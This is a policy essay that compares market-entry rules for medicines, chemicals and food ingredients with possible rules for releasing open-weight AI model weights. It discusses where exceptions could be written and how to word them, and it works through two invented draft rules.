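In July 2026 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies, software vendors and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* notes that the announcement did not specify how long participants would keep the findings to themselves. That is a serious omission, because President Trump's order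 had the NSA help plan the clearinghouse, and the NSA has its own uses for unfixed flaws.

### What model developers could borrow

A deadline for publishing weights would be useful only if someone could reduce the danger before the deadline. A developer could spend the 90 days before publication reporting flaws that its model had found, but if maintainers fixed them as slowly as they have fixed those Anthropic reported, most would still be unfixed when criminals could download the model. The developer could at least start with flaws in the few programs whose failure would do the most damage.

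Automatic publication at a deadline is also much riskier for a model's weights than for a single software flaw. If Project Zero publishes an unfixed flaw, the vendor can still fix it, and users can switch off the affected feature in the meantime. The details become less useful to attackers as more people install the fix. Once a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, software companies can fix the flaws that people have already found with it, but nobody can stop every downloaded copy from being used to find more.

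A deadline could instead apply to the agency that wants to withhold a model. It might have 90 days to give its reasons, and then have to reconsider the restriction every year, as officials do with withheld flaws under the VEP. Ten of the 39 flaws disclosed in 2023 were released after this kind of review.

A developer or agency can also reveal that it is withholding something without revealing what makes it dangerous. Since July 2025, under a trial that Willis (2025) describes, Project Zero has announced the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. An AI regulator could publish the name of each model it had held back and the date of the next review. It could also publish how many models it had considered, so that outsiders could calculate how often it chose to restrict one, which they cannot do for the VEP.

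## Market entry rules for medicines, chemicals and food ingredients

Before selling a new medicine in the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and works. A company that wants to put a new ingredient in bread can decide for itself that the ingredient is safe, without telling the FDA. US law on industrial chemicals used to be closer to the rule for bread, but has moved part of the way towards the rule for medicines.

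These rules differ most when the regulator does nothing, perhaps because it is short of staff or evidence.

| Product | What the company must do first | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New US medicine | Prove that it is safe and effective | The company cannot sell it |
| Existing US chemical, 1976 law | Nothing | It stays on sale |
| New US chemical, 1976 law | Give 90 days' notice and any test results it has | The company can make it |
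| New US chemical since 2016 | Give notice and wait for a finding on its risk | The company cannot make it |
| EU chemical | Register safety data, with more tests for larger volumes | The company can sell it once the file is complete |
| US food ingredient "generally recognized as safe" | Decide that it qualifies | The company can sell it |

### Medicines before and after 1962

Before 1962, American drug companies had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but the agency had at most 180 days to refuse, after which the company could start selling. In 1962, Congress removed the time limit, so a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. Congress also required companies to show that a drug did what they claimed. Peltzman (1973) studied the effects of these changes in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*.

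Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the old law, although some doctors had received it for testing. The requirement to prove effectiveness came from an older complaint that companies charged high prices for new drugs little better than existing ones.

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate the law's effect, Peltzman used data from before 1962 to build a model in which companies developed more drugs when prescription sales and spending on doctors rose. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year if the law had stayed the same, so he attributed the whole difference of about 25 a year to the change in the law.

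Having fewer new drugs would benefit patients if the missing ones were ineffective, so Peltzman compared the money patients saved by not buying ineffective drugs with the benefits they lost because effective ones never reached the market. The lost benefits were much larger, and the net cost was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

His model used only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so his estimate depends on the model's forecast that the number would have recovered. A comparison with Britain gives his estimate some support. The United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971. His estimate also leaves out any deaths and injuries that the law prevented.

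Critics in the 1970s called the American delay the "drug lag". William Wardell, a pharmacologist who did much of the research on it, estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. In 1975 its maker withdrew it from general use because it had seriously damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens. The benefit and the harm could both be real, but a regulator deciding in 1972 would have had good evidence only of the benefit.

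### What happened when reviews became faster

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines, and its reviews became much faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years. The extra speed was clearly worthwhile on these figures, though they leave out harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

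Many safety problems appear only after approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) studied 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 (32%), a problem later led to a prominent new warning, a public safety notice or a withdrawal. Companies withdrew only three. These problems were more common among drugs the FDA approved just before a review deadline, but less common among those it reviewed in under 200 days. Perhaps the quickest reviews were of the clearest cases, while reviewers facing a deadline felt pressure to approve doubtful ones.

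*Peltzman Revisited* examines two more recent examples. After a 2017 reform lowered the barriers to selling generic drugs, companies brought many more to market and prices fell. This discouraged some innovation, but the paper finds that the benefits to consumers were larger. It also finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Waiting was unusually harmful that year because people were dying of COVID-19 every day. The vaccine makers still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers before the FDA let them distribute the vaccines.

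### Two exceptions for patients who cannot wait

Under an exception called expanded access, a doctor can ask to treat a seriously ill patient with a drug that the FDA has not approved if the patient has no satisfactory alternative and cannot join a trial. The possible benefit must justify the risk, and supplying the drug must not disrupt the trials testing whether it works.

Congressional auditors found that the FDA allowed 99% of the nearly 5,800 requests to use unapproved drugs from fiscal years 2012 to 2015, and that it usually answered emergency requests within hours. This figure doesn't measure how many patients who wanted an unapproved drug got one, because the company also has to agree to supply it and many patients never get as far as a request to the FDA.

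AI developers could offer something similar for restricted models. When commercial models refused to analyse the code used to attack Hugging Face, a developer with an emergency procedure could have given Hugging Face temporary access to a less restricted version on the developer's servers.

The other exception, accelerated approval, began in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while trials continued. It lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign that the drug is likely to help, such as a shrinking tumour. After approval, the company usually has to run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit.

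In 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals. About half had become ordinary approvals, and companies had withdrawn about one in eight. They had not finished the confirmatory trials for the other 104, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date.

Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature birth, shows how long a provisional approval can last. The FDA approved it in 2011. In the confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, about 11% of women gave birth before 35 weeks whether they received Makena or a placebo. The drug stayed on the market until April 2023 because its maker contested the FDA's attempt to remove it. In December 2022, during the dispute, Congress let the FDA require companies to start confirmatory trials before approval and made withdrawal quicker.

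A developer could use the same approach for a closed model by opening a public service on early evidence and shutting it down if later tests went badly. The approach would not work for published weights, because nobody can withdraw them.

### Chemicals that were already on sale

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let existing chemicals stay on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proved that they posed an unreasonable risk. Stephenson (2009), in *Chemical Regulation*, testimony to Congress on behalf of its audit office, GAO, described the results after almost 33 years:

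- The EPA's inventory listed more than 83,000 chemicals, about 62,000 of which were already in use when it began its reviews in 1979.
- The EPA had required companies to test about 200 existing chemicals.
- It had banned or restricted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

Part of the reason was that before the EPA could make a company test a chemical, it had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment were exposed to large amounts of it. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. Each rule requiring tests took between two and ten years.

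Companies had little reason to run the tests voluntarily. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a bad result could only hurt sales. A company had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but 85% of these notices contained no health or safety test data. The EPA usually estimated the danger by comparing the new chemical with others of similar structure.

The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos, which causes lung cancer, became the best-known test of the law. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on almost all products that contained asbestos, reviewed more than 100 health studies, and issued the ban in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban.

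The law required the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would protect people adequately. The court said the agency should have started with the mildest option and worked upwards, comparing the costs and benefits of each, but it did not find asbestos safe. The EPA had not calculated the risk under intermediate measures because it believed no level of exposure was safe. By 2009 the agency had not completed another ban or restriction under that part of the law.

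A law that required officials to prove an open-weight model dangerous could fail in the same way. Even if they had strong evidence that it was dangerous, they might still have to prove that a licence condition, a warning or a partial delay would not be enough.

### What the 2016 reform changed

Congress rewrote the chemicals law in 2016. It dropped the least-burdensome requirement, made it easier for the EPA to order tests, and required the agency to issue a finding on the risk of each new chemical before a company could make it. The EPA has 90 days to issue this finding and can extend the deadline to 180.

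From 2017 to 2022, the EPA typically met its 90-day limit less than 10% of the time (GAO, 2023). According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, there were 1,163 such reviews in those six years, and between 53% and 90% took at least 181 days, depending on the year. In January 2026 the American Chemistry Council (2026), which represents manufacturers, counted 446 new chemicals under review, of which 409 had been under review for more than 90 days and 307 for at least a year.

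Review times like these would eliminate much or all of the benefit of releasing an AI model. In the earlier worked example, a model brings 30 units of benefit over 12 months, so a six-month review would lose 15 of them and a year-long review would lose all 30. A statutory deadline gives a developer little protection if officials can miss it without consequence.

Most completed EPA reviews of new chemical substances or uses end in an order setting conditions, rather than a ban or an unconditional approval. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the EPA found only 13 new substances or uses unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. In every other completed case, it found that there might be such a risk, which leads to an order. Some of this caution may be justified, but companies can rarely expect unconditional approval.

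The reform helped less with old chemicals, which stay on sale until the EPA acts. GAO found that the agency missed all but one of its later deadlines for the first ten chemicals it reviewed. In September 2020 the EPA completed its evaluation of a group of flame retardants known as HBCD, and the law gave it a year to propose restrictions. By mid-2026 it had not done so, and 13 other chemicals were also waiting for proposals. The EPA issued a new ban on the main type of asbestos in 2024, and industry groups challenged it in the Fifth Circuit, the court that had overturned the earlier ban.

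A slow regulator therefore protects old chemicals both from restriction and from new competitors. A company with a safer substitute may wait years for permission while customers keep buying the old product. The same could happen if an AI law applied only to new models. People could still download Kimi K3, which has weak safeguards, while officials considered a safer model that might replace it.

### Europe's rule of "no data, no market"

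The EU introduced a different system, REACH, in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register information about the chemical's dangers before selling it. The EU applied this rule to chemicals already on the market as well, but phased it in over 11 years and required fewer tests for smaller volumes. By the last main deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances.

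The system produced far more information than the American one, but studies for the European Commission put the cost to companies of the first two registration deadlines at about €2.5 billion. Spread over 21,000 substances, that would be about €120,000 each, but the money covered fewer substances, so the actual average was higher.

Officials register a chemical after checking that its file is complete, and the company can usually start selling within weeks, before anyone has examined the science. This avoids a queue like the one at the EPA but lets poor evidence through. German government researchers who checked the files for high-volume chemicals found that many of the required test results were missing or inadequate.

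For the most worrying chemicals, the EU also requires permission for each use. Stephenson explains that the company must show either that it can control the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative. The EU therefore requires data on almost all chemicals, but proof of acceptable risk for only a small group. An AI law could require test results for every capable open-weight model and hold back only those above a danger threshold. Officials would have to read the results for borderline models before the models are published, because a mistake in a model's file is harder to correct than one in a chemical's.

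### How a food exception became the normal route

In 1958 Congress required FDA approval for new food additives but exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognised as safe. People originally understood the exemption to cover ordinary ingredients such as vinegar and flour, according to Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026). But the law did not limit it to old ingredients, and a company could decide for itself that a new substance qualified, which was quicker than asking for approval.

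As written, the exemption is no easier to meet than the ordinary rule. The evidence must be as strong as for an additive, and the data needed to establish safety must be public. However, the company chooses who evaluates the evidence. Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 safety decisions that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA from 1997 to 2012. In every case, the decision-makers were employees of the manufacturer or a consulting firm, or members of a panel that one of those companies had picked.

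Since the late 1990s, companies have been able to notify the FDA of these decisions voluntarily. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the economic analysis for a proposed reform, counts 1,309 notices up to March 2025. The agency had finished with 1,215 of them:

| Result | Notices | Share of finished notices |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA had no questions | 961 | 79% |
| The company asked the FDA to stop | 231 | 19% |
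| The FDA found the evidence insufficient | 23 | 2% |

The low rejection rate is less reassuring than it looks, because a company that expects an objection can withdraw its notice first or never notify the FDA at all. Holland & Knight report that some products stayed on the market after their makers withdrew their notices.

Nobody knows how many ingredients entered the food supply without a notice to FDA. A 2011 study estimated about 1,000, based partly on interviews with the industry. FDA uses that figure as its lower limit, assumes an upper limit of 3,000 and takes 2,000 as its main estimate. If 2,000 is right, companies have notified the agency of only 40% of their decisions that an ingredient is safe. The estimate leaves out 1,740 flavourings that an industry association's expert panel has judged safe.

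The Environmental Working Group, which campaigns for stricter rules, counted 766 new food chemicals from 2000 to 2021 and found that companies had sought formal additive approval for only ten. The exemption had become the usual way to introduce a new ingredient.

Sometimes the FDA learns of a problem only after people fall ill. In 2022 about 400 people reported illness after eating a frozen lentil product containing tara flour, and more than 100 went to hospital. The FDA had never evaluated the flour, and in 2024 it concluded that the flour did not qualify for the exemption.

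### The 2026 food proposal

On 10 August 2026 the FDA proposed making the notices compulsory. Under the proposal, companies would have a year to report ingredients already on sale, using a shorter form and without submitting the safety data at first. The public could comment until 9 December, so the voluntary system remained in force in late 2026.

The proposal would require companies to tell the FDA what they are selling but would not make them wait for its approval. Food Safety Magazine (2026) reports that the FDA expects a full notice to take 180 hours to prepare, and that filing and review could take up to 405 days. The company could sell the ingredient during that time. Failing to notify the FDA would only make it more likely to examine the ingredient, and would not automatically make the ingredient unlawful. A company with weak evidence might reasonably prefer that risk to submitting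 the evidence.

The FDA expects the rule to cost about $10.5 million a year over ten years, within a range of $4.1 million to $24.6 million, but could not quantify the benefits. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, supports more transparency but wants the FDA to review ingredients before sale, according to Nutrition Insight's *US proposes self-GRAS FDA oversight and definition of ultra-processed foods*. National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) notes that the FDA had long resisted compulsory notices because it thought they would take too many staff.

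AI developers also certify themselves when they decide that their own models are below a danger threshold, as DeepSeek's staff do when they place a model in the lowest tier. The EU's AI Act is stricter, because a developer whose model is above the compute threshold has to persuade the European Commission that the model is an exception. Random audits like those planned for pathogen research would make self-certification safer, but officials can draw a fair sample only if developers must report every self-certification.

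### Where the comparison with AI fails

A company can stop selling a medicine or food when it discovers a problem. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because it increased the risk of heart attacks. The withdrawal could not help people already harmed, but patients soon stopped taking the drug. Regulators can accept imperfect tests before sale partly because withdrawing a product limits the harm from a mistake. A developer cannot recall published weights, so it needs stronger evidence before release than it would for an equally dangerous product that could be recalled.

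Some chemicals are closer to published model weights, because a ban on new products does not remove what is already in use. Many houses and offices still contain asbestos, and the EPA does not expect to propose a rule on these old uses until June 2027. But asbestos does not multiply and an owner can pay to have it removed from a building, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can make another copy at almost no cost.

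Drug trials are also a poor model for assessing many AI risks, because they measure effects on participants, and AI can harm people who never use it. A drug trial compares the health of patients given a drug with that of patients given a placebo. These patients have agreed to take part, and usually hope to benefit. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, its patients suffer although they never used the model or accepted its risks. A trial in which every user was satisfied could miss this harm entirely. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues measured whether AI helped novices complete laboratory tasks, but no ethical trial could measure how many of them would go on to attack someone.

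Paying for the evidence is also harder for AI developers. A drug company can recover the cost of its trials because, for years, a patent stops competitors from selling the same drug. A developer that publishes a model's weights lets other companies host the model and compete with its own service. If a law required the developer to pay for trials as expensive as those for medicines, it might keep the model closed even when the trials would have shown that publication was safe. Governments or a shared industry fund could pay for some of the tests, since everyone who downloads the model benefits from the results.

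## Where to write exceptions and how to word them

The wording of the food-ingredient exemption let companies bypass the FDA, and the exemption was hard to change because Congress had put it in a statute. An exception to an AI release rule could fail for the same two reasons.

### Five places for an exception

| Place | Speed of revision | Technical knowledge | Legitimacy | Resistance to pressure | Whom it binds |
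|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Years | Low | Highest | High once passed | Every developer in the country |
| Regulation or official list | Months to years | Medium | Medium | Medium | Every developer in the country |
| Technical standard or code of practice | Months to years | High | Low unless a law adopts it | Medium, since companies often help write it | Only those who sign, unless a law requires it |
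| Developer's policy | Days | Highest for its own models | Lowest | Low | One company |
| Individual decision | Hours to weeks | Depends on the officials | Depends on published reasons | Lowest | One company |

Statutes can be slow to change. Congress, for example, took 40 years to rewrite its 1976 chemicals law. That slowness also makes it hard for one company to get a statute changed quietly. Elected representatives are the right people to decide how much danger the public should accept, but they are much worse at choosing test scores. EU legislators put the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the AI Act but let the European Commission change it without a new law.

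Officials can revise a regulation faster. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, thinks even regulation is too slow for AI. He said a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. He may be right about a pass mark on a hacking test, but a rule about who has to prove what does not go out of date when a new model appears.

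The people who write technical standards know more about testing, but many work for companies the standards will affect. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a Chinese framework on AI risk from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, and CNCERT-CC, the country's computer emergency centre. Its contributors include Alibaba, which publishes model weights, and Carnegie suggests the framework may become a foundation for future policy. Özcan and colleagues would ideally put release standards into ISO certification, but they consider that formal international process too slow for AI.

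A developer can change its own policy in a day, but the change does not bind its rivals. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic warned of potentially high weapons risks from Claude Opus 4 in 2025, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But even if R1 had been more dangerous, Anthropic's policy could not have stopped DeepSeek from releasing it.

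US licences for chip exports suggest that individual decisions are the easiest to influence. Lau and colleagues report that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. The Commerce Department approved about two dozen Chinese companies, including some tied to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. This does not prove that lobbying decided any particular licence. Members of Congress have responded with a bill that would move the decision into statute by permanently banning sales of the most advanced chips to China.

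None of the five places gives a government direct power over a foreign developer. Moonshot can ignore an American statute almost as easily as Anthropic's policy, unless it wants American customers or cloud companies to use its models.

### Dividing a rule between layers

The rule is best split across several documents because its parts go out of date at different speeds. A statute should fix the default, the burden of proof, the amount of harm that society will accept, the decision-maker and the deadlines. A technical standard should specify the test and the score that triggers the exception, and a regulation should adopt each version of that standard to make it binding on every developer. An official then uses that score to decide whether the exception applies to a particular model. A developer's own policy can set stricter limits but cannot relax the official ones.

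This arrangement also suits Kaplow's analysis because it uses a rule for common questions and leaves the few models that the test fits badly to an official.

A draft bill in the US House of Representatives has some of these layers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the bill, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight. Each large developer would write its own plan for managing such risks. Licensed auditors would check every six months whether the developer was following its plan,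 and CAISI would oversee the system.

The draft sets no shared trigger linking the statute's definition to the company's plan, so two developers could set different limits for the same danger and both pass their audits. The draft also relies on disclosure and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. By contrast, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block the release of certain unsafe models, with companies able to challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and had not agreed how much power the government should have.

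Critics of delegation say it hides political choices inside technical ones. In the earlier example where harm doubles with every 10 points on a hacking test, a committee that raised the limit from 50 to 60 would double the harm society accepts. Few voters would notice, because the change would look like a technical correction. Legislators can reduce this problem by stating the acceptable harm in the statute and asking the committee only to translate it into a score. The committee should publish its reasoning, including any disagreement among its members. It would still make some political choices, because nobody can calculate the harm from a score precisely.

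Layers can also contradict each other. The June draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill she wrote with Obernolte, so that it overrides only state laws that are less strict. A developer could then meet the federal limit and still break a state's lower one. Companies can cope with this if the statute specifies which limit applies.

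A missing layer is harder to deal with. If a committee withdraws a flawed test before it has a replacement, a default-open rule has nothing to trigger a restriction, so developers may publish anything. Under a default-restricted rule, developers have no test to pass. The statute should therefore keep the flawed test in force until a new one is ready.

### Two proposals for tiers of access

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that a model should become as open as its developer can show is safe. They want government AI safety institutes to set the danger thresholds and test methods until international standards exist. A developer could show that its model is safe with a safety case, a document that states exactly why the model is safe and gives evidence for each claim. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help the institutes decide which threats to test for.

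Özcan and colleagues expect most models to remain open. For a frontier model that exceeds the danger threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest letting credentialed researchers download the weights, much as approved scientists get medical data from UK Biobank. Other researchers could use a sandbox, an isolated system where they can experiment with the model without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, and that most of the world could therefore be left without access to the most capable ones.

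The proposal lets the institutes set the thresholds, and it includes no deadline for a decision and no right of appeal. Because the developer has to show that its model is safe, the model would stay closed if an institute never finished its tests, even if the institute had found nothing wrong.

The Oxford memo by Caputo and colleagues explains in more detail how the tiers would work. Developers would sort models by expected harm into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", with the response to each tier fixed in advance. They would assess each model repeatedly, from before training until after release. A regulator could prescribe the safeguards for each tier, or it could set a limit on risk and let the developer choose the cheapest safeguards that meet it. The second method rewards developers for inventing better safeguards, but those who publish weights would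 benefit less from it. Caputo and colleagues accept that if attackers can remove the safeguards, a very capable model may be unacceptable whatever its developer does.

The memo proposes that governments and the public, rather than companies, decide how much risk is acceptable. It says regulators should eventually weigh a model's benefits, but should concentrate on harm until researchers can measure benefits better. Until then, a model that could help thousands of clinics would face the same limit as one that nobody needs, so the memo's approach is more restrictive than its even-handed language suggests.

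Industry groups reject limits of this kind, although they have mostly argued against bans rather than these two proposals. In the July 2026 letter, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others warned against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they cut costs in many industries, as Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. A tiered system that left most models open would preserve most of those savings, but it would still ban the open release of models in its top tier.

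The Manhattan Institute wants American companies to publish models that are good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe to release, but concedes that the range of such models may be narrow. If the best Chinese open-weight model scored 58 on a hacking test and American law set the limit at 55, there might be no such models with strong coding skills. In that case, American companies could publish only models that many programmers had little reason to choose, while anyone could still download the Chinese one.

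### Choosing the form of an exception

A closed list names every case that an exception covers, such as models that complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. Developers can predict how it will apply, but it may omit a new danger. An open-ended clause can cover that danger but makes ordinary cases less certain. For example, the White House's voluntary testing scheme applies to closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the scheme, companies and officials could interpret that phrase differently.

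Drafters can combine a closed list with an open-ended clause. The list would cover known dangers, and the clause would let the agency stop a model that posed an equally serious danger not on the list. The agency would have to give written reasons, and its power over the model would end after 90 days unless it added the danger to the list. This lets officials respond to unexpected dangers without using the clause for every difficult case.

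Some exceptions apply automatically when a condition is met, as when American records of historical value open after 25 years. Others apply only when someone invokes them. If an agency has to invoke a restriction, a dangerous model may be published before the agency's busy staff act. If researchers have to invoke a right of access, a university without lawyers may never do so. An automatic exception is safer for a danger that a test can measure, while one that must be invoked makes more sense when an official has to examine unusual facts.

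A developer can certify that its own model qualifies for an exception, or an independent party can confirm it. The food-ingredient exemption shows the danger of relying on self-certification, but requiring an outside test for every small model would waste money. Caputo and colleagues suggest a safety buffer that puts borderline models in the higher tier and widens when measurements are less precise. If the limit is 60 and the test is accurate to within 5 points, a developer might certify its own model up to a score of 55 and need outside confirmation above that. Senate negotiators have disagreed over who should run the tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar says any agreement must make developers work with government experts, according to Stan.

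An exception can also be permanent or have a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless someone renews it. The disclosure and audit rules in the June draft would expire after three years. When a permission to publish expires, developers have to stop publishing new models, but everyone keeps the weights they have already downloaded. When a restriction expires, the developer can publish the weights, and that can't be reversed. Drafters can reduce the risk that a restriction ends because an official forgot to renew it by requiring the agency to confirm in writing that it is letting the restriction end.

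### Clauses that can swallow the rule

Emergency clauses let officials act before they have the usual evidence. A government might need to stop a release within hours, or a hospital under attack might need a model with fewer safeguards. But a government that can renew an emergency order indefinitely has little reason to use the ordinary procedure. The clause should specify which dangers it covers, end each order after perhaps 14 days, and require a court to approve any extension. Emergency access should be through the developer's service, because the developer can end that access after the emergency but can't recall copies of the weights.

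A rival-release clause lets a developer publish a model because an equivalent is already available. DeepSeek published V3.2 in December 2025 without reporting any safety tests, and Transformer warned that American companies might then ask why they should not release dangerous models too. If the clause required only a "comparable" rival, a developer might be able to cite almost any release. The Wire China reported that Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 on a leaderboard for designing websites and apps within a day of K3's release in July 2026. Under such a clause, a developer could have cited that result to justify publishing a model as good as Fable 5 at hacking, although the leaderboard did not measure hacking.

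The rival-release clause should therefore require that people can already download the rival's weights, and that an independent tester has found the same dangerous ability in both models. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. These assessments would give developers and officials a common set of facts, though three days is too short for worst-case training. CNAS also argues that these systems should be judged by what they can do, not only by how far they trail American ones. A fixed ceiling would apply this principle to the clause by keeping the most dangerous models private even if a rival had published something similar.

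Research clauses can fail because "researcher" is a broad word. Every AI company employs researchers, and a criminal can enrol at a university. Giving approved institutions the weights also creates a risk of leaks. If each institution has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a year, 10 institutions have about a 5% chance of at least one leak, but 200 have about a 63% chance. One leak is enough to make the model public. The clause should offer a sandbox first and allow downloads only for research that cannot be done in one, with a fixed limit on the number of copies.

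A developer should be able to apply again after a refusal, because its model or the available evidence may change. But if it can keep repeating the same test, a dangerous model will probably pass eventually. The test in the earlier worked example missed 20% of dangerous models. If each attempt were independent, a dangerous model would have about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The agency should accept a new application only if something relevant has changed, and it should consider all the results together.

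### The same model under two draft rules

The following two rules are invented. Both apply only to models that score at least 40 on a quick screening test for hacking, so developers can publish weaker models without asking permission. Both use the same main test, which an outside tester runs after training a copy of the model to be as good at hacking as possible. The danger limit on the main test is a score of 60.

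| Clause | Default-open rule | Default-restricted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The developer may publish the weights 30 days after filing the test results. | The developer may not publish the weights without permission. |
| Trigger for the exception | The agency shows that the true score is more likely than not to be 60 or above. | The developer shows that the whole range of likely scores is below 60. |
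| Evidence | The outside test and anything the agency adds | The outside test and anything the developer adds |
| Decision-maker | The agency, with written reasons | The agency, with written reasons |
| Deadline | 30 days after filing | 30 days after filing |
| If the deadline passes | The developer may publish. | The weights stay private. |
| Appeal | The agency must ask a court to confirm its restriction, and the court has 60 days to rule. | The developer may appeal to a court, which has 60 days to rule. |
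| Sunset clause | Each restriction ends after 12 months unless the agency proves its case again. | The permission requirement ends after three years unless legislators renew it. |

Under the default-open rule, the agency must go to court, as in *Freedman*, while under the default-restricted rule it is up to the developer to do so. In both cases the weights stay private until the court decides.

A developer files results for a model that scores 58, with a range of likely scores from 53 to 63. If the errors follow a bell curve and the range covers 95% of them, there is about a 22% chance that the true score is 60 or above. The agency cannot show that a true score of 60 or above is more likely than not, so the developer may publish the weights under the default-open rule. Under the default-restricted rule, the developer must keep the weights private because part of the range is above 60.

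The two rules agree about most other models. With the same margin of error, both allow publication at a test result of 52 and both prevent it at 64. They differ only when the result is between 55 and 60, a band as wide as the margin of error. A more precise test would therefore reduce the disagreement without a change to either rule.

Two more exceptions would bring the rules closer together:

- **Unclear results.** If the range includes 60, the weights stay private for another 90 days while an outside tester runs a larger test. The developer may meanwhile offer a public service with safeguards, and approved researchers may use a sandbox.
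- **Missed deadlines.** If the agency does not decide in time, the case goes to an independent panel, which has 14 days to decide.

The borderline model now gets a second test under either rule. Suppose that test is accurate to within 2 points and replaces the first result. Both rules would allow publication at a score of 56 and prevent it at 63. At 59, the rules would still lead to different decisions, because 60 is within 2 points but the true score is probably lower. Given the first result, there is about a 73% chance that the second score will lead to the same decision under both rules.

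With the extra test, the developer waits about four months in total. In the earlier example, a model brought 30 units of benefit over a year, so a four-month delay would lose 10 of them. If the public service provided two-thirds of the benefit during that time, the loss would be only about 3 units.

The panel similarly prevents a slow agency from deciding the case by doing nothing. If the panel is late too, the default applies, and the developer may publish under a default of release but not under a default of restriction. The default also determines the outcome when the larger test is inconclusive, so legislators still have to choose which mistake they would rather risk in those cases.
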